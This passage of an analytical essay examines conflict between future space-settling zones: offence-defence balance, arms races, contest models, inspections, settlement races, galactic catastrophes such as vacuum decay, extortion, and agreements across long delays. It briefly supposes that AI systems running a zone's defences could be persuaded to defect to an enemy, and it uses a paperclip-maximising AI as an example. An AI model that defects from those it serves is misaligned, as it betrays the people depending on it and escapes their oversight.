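*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As offence gets stronger, the states' welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. Zones around neighbouring stars might be in that middle range, safe from conquest only as long as they maintain large forces.

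Near a planet, the advantage may instead lie with the attacker. Satellites follow predictable orbits and usually have little armour and few places to hide. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that space removes most of what helps defenders on land, such as concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies. It also removes much of what weakens an attack on land as it advances. Kleitz proposes defending with a "parallel offensive", an immediate counterattack that stops the enemy from keeping the initiative. He accepts that this could give both sides a reason to strike first.

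The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* takes the opposite view. It applies the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's argument that defence is the stronger form of war, provided the defender has prepared. For satellites, preparation means spreading functions across many craft, hardening them, making them manoeuvrable and watching what other states do in orbit. The article concedes that the systems now in orbit can't use these advantages, so the disagreement is partly about whether to judge today's satellites or better ones. Both sides expect the defender to counterattack, but they disagree about whether it can withstand the first strike.

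Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. An attacker achieves little by shooting down such a network one satellite at a time. But The Space Force Journal describes a nuclear detonation in low orbit as a cheap way of "resetting the board", since it could disable a great many satellites at once. Zones sharing a planet or a star system would have to worry about both kinds of attack.

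### Where the defence could fail

A commenter on Wiblin's video suggested that attackers might be able to hide a launch by using light sails, or beams with almost no spread, which would leave no visible plume. A cold, dark projectile would be hard to spot between galaxies, where there is very little gas for it to hit. Inside a galaxy, gas can be ten million times denser. At one particle per cubic centimetre, a projectile moving at 0.9c would absorb about 120 kilowatts per square metre of its front surface, enough to make it glow. A defender with sensors far from its habitats would probably still have years of warning, but one that relied on seeing launches might get no warning.

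An attacker could also saturate a zone's defences by sending more projectiles than the defender can track. During the Cold War, adding a warhead usually cost less than adding the interceptors to stop it, partly because the defender had to protect every possible target. Galactic defenders have more time to respond, but many more targets to protect. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) finds that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, rising investment on both sides favours offence at first, as attackers exploit gaps in the defences, but favours defence once spending is high enough. If galactic war works in a similar way, saturation is most dangerous to zones that have only just begun to build defences. Randomly scattered fragments are less of a threat, because even a trillion of them spread evenly over the disc of the Milky Way would be more than 5,000 AU apart.

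A large lead in industry is harder to counter. According to the critique, Millidge assumes equal opponents and so partly assumes the result. Comparing equals is a reasonable way to isolate the offence-defence balance from the balance of power, as Fearon recommends, but a real division might produce very unequal zones. In *Stratified Utopia*, the inner zone might hold 1% of everything and its neighbours 99%. If the inner zone spent a tenth of its resources on defence, it could hold out against neighbours spending everything they had only if conquest took about 990 times as many resources as defence. At any ratio above 10, conquest would use more resources than it gained. A small zone's safety therefore depends mostly on its neighbours being motivated by resources. Neighbours who objected to how it lived might attack even at a loss.

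Some small zones would also be unable to use the best defence, which is to scatter their people across space so that an enemy cannot find them. A group that wants to live among the Earth's forests and holy places could not do this without giving up the purpose of its zone. It would have to defend a target whose position an enemy could predict millions of years ahead. Stronger sensors would help against projectiles but not against lasers, which arrive without warning. The threat of retaliation might deter a laser attack if the zone could keep enough weapons hidden and moving, but this would be much less reliable than being impossible to find.

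New physics could overturn the whole analysis. The same commenter imagined a probe carrying one end of a wormhole, through which an attacker could send reinforcements instantly. Defenders could use wormholes too, and nobody knows whether anyone could build one, so there is little basis for saying which side would gain. This uncertainty is still a reason to doubt confident predictions about billions of years.

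Millidge also leaves out spies, hacking and persuasion, and treats each civilisation as largely united. Strong borders do little against a message that convinces a zone's own people, or the AI systems that run its defences, to change sides. Such a defection would be hard even to detect across a galaxy about 100,000 light years wide. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* predicts that, because of this size, a galaxy's defence would consist of loosely linked regional commands, and any of them might turn on the others. The attacker would then be inside the galaxy, where distance protects the defenders much less.

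Defence is weakest at the start of settlement. Wiblin stresses that humanity, living on one planet with a predictable orbit, has none of the protections he describes. He thinks an alien attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, since none has come in the past billion years. Zones founded by people from Earth could not rely on that record, because they would know where their neighbours were and might finish their defences at different times. A zone that settled its region a few thousand years before the others could attack them while they were still few and concentrated around their first stars.

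### What secure borders protect

If zones survive this early period and lie far enough apart, they should rarely gain from conquest. In Wiblin's example, an AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would end up with more by converting its own galaxy and defending it than by invading the next one. Shifts in power also matter less, because a declining zone that could never have won has no reason to attack before it weakens further. Wiblin sees an attacker that values destruction for its own sake as a possible exception, though other civilisations would see its campaign and might intervene. An attacker that only wanted its neighbour to stop some practice could probably achieve this with fewer resources by negotiating.

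Whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it. Wiblin expects that a settlement phase lasting a few million years will almost entirely determine who controls the universe's resources from then on. This permanence would preserve an unfair division as well as a fair one, and the prospect of keeping whatever they take gives groups a strong reason to hurry.

Distance protects cruel zones as well as peaceful ones. If outsiders learned that a distant zone was torturing its inhabitants, their news could be millions of years old. They could attack its planets with lasers, but that would kill the people they wanted to help. Rescuing anyone would take an invasion, which is the least promising kind of attack. A guardian based elsewhere would face the same problems, so to protect people in a distant zone, it would need forces there before the zone finished building its defences.

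## Arms races and races for unclaimed territory

Zones that never fight can still lose much of what they own by arming against each other or by racing to claim territory that nobody holds yet. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why even contented states arm. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A navy that protects a country's shipping can also blockade its neighbours, whereas bars on a house's windows don't threaten the people next door. Before the First World War, the British objected that a superior German fleet would let Germany's army invade Britain, while no British naval victory would help Britain invade Germany. But the Germans knew that the British fleet could already seize their colonies and trade.

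Jervis compares disarmament to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but any hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit instead. Planners can also overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 covered what would happen if Britain built a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did. It favoured building.

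States that can survive being caught off guard can wait before reacting to a possible threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was fairly unconcerned about revolutions on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Distance and strong defences should therefore make zones less suspicious of each other as well as safer. But Jervis adds that the security dilemma is worse when losing independence would do a state more harm, as when the states involved have very different ideologies.

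### How much a contest can consume

Economists often study such competition with a simple model in which two equal sides compete for a prize worth R, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If A spends x and B spends y, A can expect to gain R·x/(x + y) − x. A should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when R·y/(x + y)² = 1. The sides are equal, so x = y, and each spends R/4, which makes their total spending half the value of the prize.

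If the prize is worth 100, each of the two sides spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. If both spent only 10, each could expect 40, but either could then raise its spending to 22 and expect about 47. With n equal sides and a prize worth R, each spends R(n − 1)/n². Ten sides competing for a prize of 100 would therefore each spend 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, and together use up 90% of its value.

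Real states spend far less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of world output. One likely reason is that states compete only over what the winner can take, which excludes most of what they own. A few changes to the two-sided contest show how much such conditions matter.

| Conditions | Share of all resources consumed |
|---|---|
| Everything is open to capture | 50% |
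| Spending is less decisive (Hirshleifer's m is ½ instead of 1) | 25% |
| One side holds the prize, and its spending counts 20 times as much as the attacker's | 9% |
| Secure borders protect nine-tenths of the resources | 5% |

Repeated dealings can reduce the loss further. Suppose the two sides agree to spend nothing and split the prize equally in every round. One side could cheat and take a whole prize with a token force, but each side would go back to spending R/4 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is better for both if each values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, so the agreement is harder to keep when news travels slowly. The calculation also assumes that the victim survives to rearm.

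Alliances can also reduce waste because their members put less effort into fighting outsiders. *On The Stability Of Group Formation* (Garfinkel 2004) models people who pool their efforts in a contest and then divide what their group wins. If ten people form two groups of five that share equally, instead of competing alone, the share of the prize consumed by the contest falls from 90% to 10%. Nobody tries very hard, because each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only a fifth of the benefit. If the members of the winning group instead fight over the prize, the total loss is 82%. An alliance of zones would therefore save little unless it could settle its internal disputes without much waste. It would also be weak against an outsider whose members all contributed fully.

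### Deterrence as the loss

Arming can be wasteful even when each side understands the other perfectly. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also give them more influence over disputed issues. They can agree to limit their forces, but only to levels at which neither would rather attack.

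The cost of deterrence tightens this limit. A state that spends heavily on its army gains less from peace, so attacking becomes relatively more attractive. Its neighbour then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the neighbour too. This can happen even if neither state misreads the other's intentions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* builds on this model and finds that states do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage.

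Peace without any arms is possible in some models. In one by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), it depends on how destructive war would be, how much of each side's output is secure, and how resources are distributed at the start. Transferring resources beforehand can make peace more likely, but not for every starting distribution. An unequal division might therefore lead to spending on arms that a more equal one would avoid.

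### Why arms control is rare

If both sides lose by arming, they should want to stop. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections could remove that fear. In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections have no military side effects, because inspectors could then watch everything and the two sides would save the cost of arming without either becoming weaker.

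Inspections that detect cheating can also reveal a zone's military weaknesses. Suppose a zone would gain 20 by cheating unnoticed and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. It will comply if it expects them to catch it at least 40% of the time. But if inspectors can reach that rate only by visiting bases whose layout would help an attacker, the zone may be safer refusing inspection. Coe and Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security. When the trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other.

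In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance without exposing the designs of other missiles. The treaty eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that they could not accept this themselves. The later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the forbidden type without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both sides thought the checks were good enough. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several agreements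 that states have since abandoned.

Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War failed. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have exposed his security arrangements while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators did establish this after the invasion, when the regime had fallen and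 inspections could no longer endanger it.

Rivals can limit some weapons without inspectors. The great powers managed to limit battleships between the world wars because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. Zones could perhaps police giant lasers or launch facilities in the same way, but not software. A neutral monitor might report only whether each side was complying. This would work only if both sides trusted the monitor and neither could infiltrate it the way the CIA reportedly infiltrated weapons inspections in Iraq.

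### The race to arrive first

The search for security can push states into empty territory. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every time he discussed guarding the "gateways of India", they had moved further from India. In space, territory would also be valuable for its own sake, and whoever arrived first might keep it permanently.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what would happen if nobody enforced property rights in unsettled star systems. Colonies grow and launch "seeds" towards new systems, losing some on the way. If each frontier colony founded two more on average, its descendants could give up some of that growth to travel faster, and would pull ahead of everyone else. At a stable frontier, therefore, an average of only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, and the rest of its growth goes into staying in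 front. Colonists who would rather stop and build something lasting fall behind. Hanson likens the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The argument holds only if settlement lasts many generations and colonies are independent enough to follow different strategies. Hanson acknowledges that the model leaves out slower settlers who might use what the first wave left, as well as coordination among colonies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

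Using more resources would also probably add little speed. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it builds probes from a fraction f of its resources and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light.

| Share of resources burned | Speed as a fraction of c | Years to travel 1,000 light years |
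|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.436 | 2,294 |
| 50% | 0.866 | 1,155 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 1,005 |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 1,000.05 |

Burning 99% of the material instead of 90% saves about five years and leaves a tenth as much for probes. But five years would be enough to win the race, so poor returns on speed do not by themselves make racers stop. Physical limits might, because dust and radiation would destroy probes above some speed, making any further energy useless. Sandberg concludes that reaching this limit would take very little compared with the territory gained.

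Sandberg and Hanson disagree largely because they make different assumptions about travel. Hanson's settlers make many short hops and may burn much of each new system to reach the next. Sandberg's probes can cross between galaxies in a few long stages, so they have far fewer opportunities for waste. Racers at the speed limit might still send huge numbers of extra probes in the hope that one arrives first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. If each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the tickets, the contest is the same as the original one, though neither side can use more resources than it owns at launch. Forethought is unsure how large the waste would be, but says that in the worst case racing would favour "locust" values, under which the only goal is to acquire and consume more.

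### Outgrowing everyone else

Sandberg finds that if two technologically mature groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can claim everything, unless the other surprises it. The richer group sends equally heavy but slightly faster probes to the same targets. An earlier race for the Sun's energy might therefore decide a race for the universe.

In a race to build a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, the value of a head start depends on how quickly the industry doubles. Starting a year early gives a lead of 15% if the industry doubles every five years, but about 4,000 to 1 if it doubles every month. An early builder might disguise its first collectors as power supplies for asteroid mining, and could later put others closer to the Sun, where they would shade a rival's collectors. But growth on Earth might be so fast that one group would have a decisive lead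 before the space race began.

A group with more resources can still lose a race over a long distance. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes 200 light years at 0.83c, and they arrive after 240 years. Its weaker rival would need 361 years to go directly, but can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, so this strategy only works against an opponent who makes a mistake.

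### Claims, delays and speed limits

Agreeing on claims before anyone leaves is the most direct remedy, because reaching a star first would no longer give a settler ownership of it. Fixed shares of sunlight and asteroid material would also cap how far any zone could outgrow the others. But Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce claims against settlers travelling close to the speed of light. Strong defences also make enforcement harder. Sandberg assumes that settled resources are safe from invaders, since an occupant could destroy them rather than surrender them, but a thief could make the same threat as a rightful owner.

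A delay before settlement would give zones time to agree on claims, and they could lose little by waiting. If waiting raises probe speed from 0.5c to 0.6c, probes sent 1,000 light years away arrive earlier after any delay of less than 333 years. Over a billion light years, even a speed gain of one-billionth of c makes up for a year's wait. However, a weak group that expects to lose a fair race has good reason to launch early and in secret. A delay without an agreement on claims would also give everyone time to prepare for a bigger race.

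Speed limits would save fuel, but the zone that launched first or sent the most probes could still win, so the rules would also have to cover launch dates and numbers of probes. Even tiny violations could decide a long race. Forethought would put an AI night-watchman on each probe to enforce anti-racing rules, because settlers can't be held to an agreement once they are far enough away, a problem Sandberg also warns about. Speed limits would be much easier to maintain if claims to stars were secure, since a probe that broke the limit would only reach its own star early.

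## Harms that cross borders, from physical catastrophe to extortion

Secure borders and agreed claims to the stars do little against harms that don't require conquest, such as a spreading physical catastrophe, extortion or cruelty inside a zone. Zones would need some way to detect these harms in time, deter them or repair the damage.

### One accident among a hundred billion systems

Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that spreading into space protects a civilisation only from disasters that stay local. An asteroid might destroy one planet and leave survivors on others, which is why people often argue that spreading out makes a civilisation safer. But some catastrophes could spread across a galaxy from wherever they began, and every independent settlement is one more place where one could start.

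In a comment on Stone's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord combined both effects in a simple model. In each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilisation ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The risk per century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million, and then rises, reaching 63% with a million planets.

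Even a tiny risk per system adds up across a galaxy. Suppose a galaxy has 10¹¹ independent star systems, and each has a one-in-10¹² chance per century of triggering a catastrophe that destroys them all. The expected number of triggers is 0.1 per century, so the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The galaxy's half-life is ln 2/0.1 centuries, or about 700 years. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without a trigger is about one in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, each system's risk would have to be more than a million times lower.

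These figures measure the time until the first trigger. A catastrophe spreading at the speed of light would still need up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If the systems are spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years wide, one at the centre has a 50% chance of surviving for about 17,000 years. By then many neighbouring systems would be gone, though no one at the centre could know it.

Each zone could run this risk while behaving responsibly by ordinary standards. The astrobiologist Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, describes an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. The traditional benchmark is the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, about one in 100 million per year. The risk from a single system in the example is a million times smaller than this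 benchmark, but the combined risk from all the systems is 100,000 times larger.

### What physics allows

Stone lists ten kinds of catastrophe that might destroy a galactic civilisation and guesses how likely each is to be possible. Physics supports some of them much better than others, as these five show.

| Danger | What it depends on | Chance that it is possible (Stone's guess) | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation (Stone's guess) |
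|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating craft | Known physics, but engineering far beyond today's | 100% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | A tested theory extended far beyond the tested energies | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | A hypothetical form of matter | 20% | 80% |
| Altered constants of nature | Speculation | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | Speculation | 10% | 50% |

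The 10% figures are placeholders, and Stone says a conservative guess would be closer to 1%. Stone also suspects the list contains fewer than half of the real dangers, though nobody can check this.

Self-replicating craft are the best-supported danger on the list and also the easiest to fight, because a settled galaxy would probably notice them early. Stone thinks attackers would eventually win, but acknowledges that this is a minority view. Zones could also rebuild after an attack if they had kept copies of what they valued in many places.

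Nobody could rebuild after vacuum decay. The Standard Model of particle physics implies that empty space may be metastable, meaning it could drop into a lower-energy state. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, finds that the best current measurements point to instability, though their margins of error still allow for stability. Triggering the decay would take about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons. Their total energy might be only 500 joules, enough to lift 50 kg by one metre, but it would have to fit into a region billions of times narrower than a proton. Two colliding particles, however energetic, have a negligible chance of producing this arrangement, so cosmic rays are safe. Strumia speculates that several carefully arranged beams might do it, in a collider enormously more powerful than today's.

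Physicists disagree about whether any technology could trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues approached 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) and received 20 answers. The average estimate that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6%, but six people chose 50%, often to say that they had no idea. Assuming it is metastable, the reported average chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay was 18.8%. That figure looks too low, because the individual answers described in the paper imply an average of at least 25%. Either average is a poor summary, because 11 people answered zero and five answered 90% or more.

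Some who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the decay would have happened naturally by now. Strumia's analysis weakens this argument, because natural collisions don't bring the necessary particles together in the right way. The high estimates came from people who think that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden, in another comment on Stone's essay, objects that physics also describes a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which nobody could build because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at 70% but concludes that triggering decay deliberately is probably impossible.

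### Testing the calculation

The calculation treats each system's risk as independent, but the catastrophe is physically possible either everywhere or nowhere. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that it is possible, and that if it is, each system runs the original risk of one in 10¹² per century. The average risk per system is then one in 10¹³ per century. If those risks were independent, catastrophe would be almost certain within 100,000 years. But the probability never exceeds 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no experiment can cause it. Michael St Jules raised this kind of objection in the discussion of Stone's essay. Stone replied that a civilisation might never be able to tell whether it was completely safe or only very nearly safe, which is true but doesn't make disaster inevitable.

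The risk might also fall over time. If the expected number of triggers started at 0.1 per century and halved every century, the total over all future time would be 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. Ord points out that surviving indefinitely requires steady reductions of this kind. But almost every system has to improve, since one careless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe. Knowledge of how to cause one might also spread faster than the precautions.

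Ord suspects that the number of independently governed systems matters more than the number of people, because a well-run system can restrain its most reckless members. A thousand zones that each enforced strict rules across a hundred million systems could be much safer than a hundred billion independent governments, but a mistake in a zone's rules would affect all its systems. Ord also suggests settlements that could not cause a galactic catastrophe, such as low-technology societies or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. Such limits might suit a zone founded on a simple way of life, but not one founded to study physics.

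The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually end all contact between groups of galaxies that are not bound to each other by gravity, so no catastrophe in one group will be able to reach zones in another. Jelle Donders, in an exchange about Stone's essay, put this at 100 to 150 billion years from now for the Milky Way and its neighbours, which is more than 140 million of the half-lives in the example. Donders first thought that fast probes could escape each other's reach much sooner by flying in opposite directions. Dan Keys corrected this, because velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. Two probes that each leave home at 0.7c separate at only 0.94c as measured from either one, so a signal from one can still catch the other. Expansion will not separate zones within the same galaxy.

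### The dispute over a Hobbesian universe

Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argued in Nautilus (2018) that zones unable to rely on distance would fail to restrain each other. The result would resemble Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. Settlers would diverge in biology as well as culture, until some doubted whether others were conscious. Mistrust would lead to arms races, as in Jervis's security dilemma. No central government could respond in time, since a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away. Deterrence would also fail, because a victim could not tell which of billions of civilisations had attacked.

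Ćirković rejects nearly every step of this argument. Defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage, and raiders could find undefended stars elsewhere. Beings no longer shaped by natural selection should also lose the aggression it produced. Diversity will increase on Earth even if nobody leaves, and Ćirković argues that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to suppress it. A government powerful enough to prevent divergence could therefore be worse than the wars it was meant to stop.

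Ćirković has the better argument about conquest, at least between distant and well-prepared zones. But the claim about aggression proves little. A declining zone may attack because it cannot trust a rival's promises, even if neither side is aggressive by temperament.

The case for dismissing superweapons is also incomplete. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would require converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and he reasonably dismisses such a weapon. But vacuum decay would spread by itself, so an attacker would only have to start it. Ćirković calls the idea that the vacuum is metastable pure speculation, which is too strong given how divided physicists are. Torres mentions that a suicidal cult might trigger vacuum decay, and Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Threats of retaliation would deter neither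 kind of attacker, since both would expect to die with everyone else.

### Threats and trades

A zone can profit by threatening harm that it would rather not carry out. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on compromise, distinguish trades from threats by comparing each with what would have happened if the other party had never existed. Suppose a zone values its situation at 100. A neighbour offers it something worth 40 in exchange for resources worth 30, and it accepts and ends up with 110. Another neighbour instead demands the same resources and threatens to do something that the zone would count as a loss of 50. The zone ends up with 70 if it pays, and with 50 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. It may therefore pay, but it would have been better off if that neighbour had never existed.

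Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a target may doubt that it would happen. Binding commitments remove that doubt. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help zones keep the promises that peace depends on. The same technology could let a zone bind itself to carry out a threat. If its target had also bound itself never to give in, the harm would happen even though both sides would have preferred to avoid it.

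Even rare executed threats can do great damage. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. If a unit of resources can do 99 times as much harm as good, executed threats that use 1% of all resources cancel out the value of the other 99%. Other views limit how much good things can add to the value of the world, but not how much bad things can take away. On those views, even a large and flourishing civilisation cannot compensate for enough executed threats. Views that weigh good and bad equally and set no such limits are much less sensitive to rare threats.

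Extortion does harm even when the victims always give in. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others. If so, they could lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat. There is little public research on how often this might happen, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all parties would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. A zone that expects to gain from threats has a reason to reject the law unless the others pay it to sign, and that payment would reward extortion. The law would also need a workable definition of a threat. A zone that plans, for its own reasons, to do something its neighbours hate might accept payment to stop. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a plan invented to extract the payment. Even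 a good law could fail if one zone became strong enough to ignore it.

Distance may help a little against extortion. A threatener gains nothing from carrying out a threat unless someone finds out, and news from many light years away is slow and hard to verify. But a zone that had already committed itself to carrying out a threat might do so anyway.

### Suffering behind secure borders

Some harms stay inside the zone that causes them. Torres suggests that with so many future beings, someone would eventually run simulations in which billions of minds suffer. Ćirković objects that this ignores the good lives that others would create. Those good lives may matter for deciding whether to settle space, but they wouldn't help the minds in the simulations, and outsiders would still have to decide how to respond.

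Aviel Parrack observed in a comment on Stone's essay that strong defences also protect abusers. Outsiders might not learn of the abuse, because a distant computer's waste heat doesn't show whether the minds inside it are happy or miserable. Ending trade would put pressure on a zone that depends on its neighbours, but probably not on one that controls whole star systems. If outsiders could neither invade nor apply other pressure, a few might resort to the kind of catastrophe Stone fears, because it would end the suffering by destroying everything.

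### What punishment can deter

Punishment deters a harm only if others can identify who caused it, survive it and take away something the offender values. The offender must also be able to choose otherwise, so punishment cannot deter pure accidents, though fear of it can make people more careful.

| Harm | Can others detect it in time? | Can punishment deter it? | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
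| Vacuum decay | Not once it starts, since it arrives as fast as any warning | Hardly, because nobody within its reach survives to punish it | No |
| Self-replicating craft | Often, if zones keep watch | Yes, if the makers can be traced and want to survive | Largely, from copies kept elsewhere |
| Extortion | Yes, because the target has to know of the threat | Sometimes, but not once the threatener has bound itself to act | Others can return payments but cannot undo an executed threat |
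| Suffering inside a zone | Often not | Only if the zone needs something from outsiders | Others may stop it but cannot undo it |

Zones could therefore rely on the threat of punishment to deter many releases of replicators and some extortion, provided the punishment would come soon enough to matter. They would have to prevent vacuum decay, binding commitments to carry out threats, and hidden suffering from starting at all. That could mean banning certain machines, inspecting others, or sending a night-watchman with the first settlers. All of these measures would restrict zones that have done nothing wrong, but Rothbard's objection to such bans is harder to defend when waiting for proof of guilt could leave nobody alive to act on it.

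## Keeping agreements without a sovereign

Most agreements between zones would not put a galaxy's survival at stake, so a victim could live through one betrayal and punish the cheater afterwards. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party expects to lose more from that punishment than it would gain by cheating.

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every year, two zones each decide whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year a zone does better by cheating, whatever its neighbour does. But suppose each zone keeps the agreement only until the other breaks it, and then cheats forever. A zone that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the later losses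 are worth 2d/(1 − d), so it gains nothing overall by cheating when d is at least one half.

Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each zone expects the other to cheat forever, neither gains by being the only one to keep the agreement, so mutual cheating is also stable.

### How delay weakens punishment

Punishment can start only once the victim finds out about the cheating. Suppose the news takes L years to arrive, and the cheater gains 2 a year until then and loses 2 a year from then on. At a yearly discount rate r, the years after L make up a fraction e^(−rL) of the total value of the future. The agreement holds if this fraction is at least half, so rL can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

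| Delay before punishment | Typical distance | Highest discount rate at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Neighbouring stars | 17% a year |
| 10 years | Nearby stars | 6.9% |
| 100,000 years | Opposite edges of the Milky Way | 0.0007% |
| 2.5 million years | The Milky Way and Andromeda | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the punishment takes effect as soon as the victim hears the news. If the punishment must also travel, as when the victim stops sending goods, the delay at least doubles and the highest workable rate falls by at least half. Reducing the payoff from cheating helps surprisingly little. If that payoff were 3.02 instead of 5, the future would need to keep only 1% of its weight, but the highest workable rate would rise less than sevenfold.

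Groups that care about the distant future as much as the present may still be unable to keep a deal across long delays, because their discount rate also has to include the chance that the relationship ends, for example through a disaster or a change in one side's values. For a deal between the Milky Way and Andromeda to hold, that chance must be below about one in 3.6 million per year. In the earlier example of a galaxy with a half-life of 700 years, the chance is about one in a thousand per year.

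Agreements can in principle survive late news. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers proved in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (2011) that if players are patient enough and the delay has an upper limit, they can sustain any outcome that patient players could sustain with immediate news. Their method splits the game into separate threads. If news takes up to nine years, the decisions in years 1, 11, 21 and so on form one thread, and those in years 2, 12, 22 and so on form another. By the time of the next decision in a thread, everyone knows what happened at the previous one. Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game with ten years between rounds, which gives the same 6.9% limit as in the table.

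Agreements that last a limited time are harder to sustain. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) models two players with one agent each at many locations. Each location hosts one round, in random order, and an agent that sees cheating sends an alarm through the network. With the payoffs used here and a large number of rounds, the paper's condition guarantees cooperation if an alarm can reach every location within about 29% of the game's length. By that standard, an agreement that relied on alarms from Andromeda would have to run for at least 8.5 million years.

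Experiments also suggest that people cooperate more when they can respond to each other quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. When the students could see and answer each other's moves immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. When the minute was split into eight rounds, the rate was less than half as high, and with a single round it was close to zero. In further sessions of two to 60 rounds, cooperation fell almost linearly as the rounds got longer. The length of play and the payoffs stayed the same, so the difference came from how quickly a player could react.

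### Earl and Andy

Reciprocity also requires that a victim be able to recognise cheating. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses this condition for reciprocity between states, along with the prospect of future dealings. Forethought gives an example in which both conditions fail. Earl lives on Earth and wants more copies of himself. Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Earl agrees to make some hedonium, and Andy agrees to run some copies of Earl.

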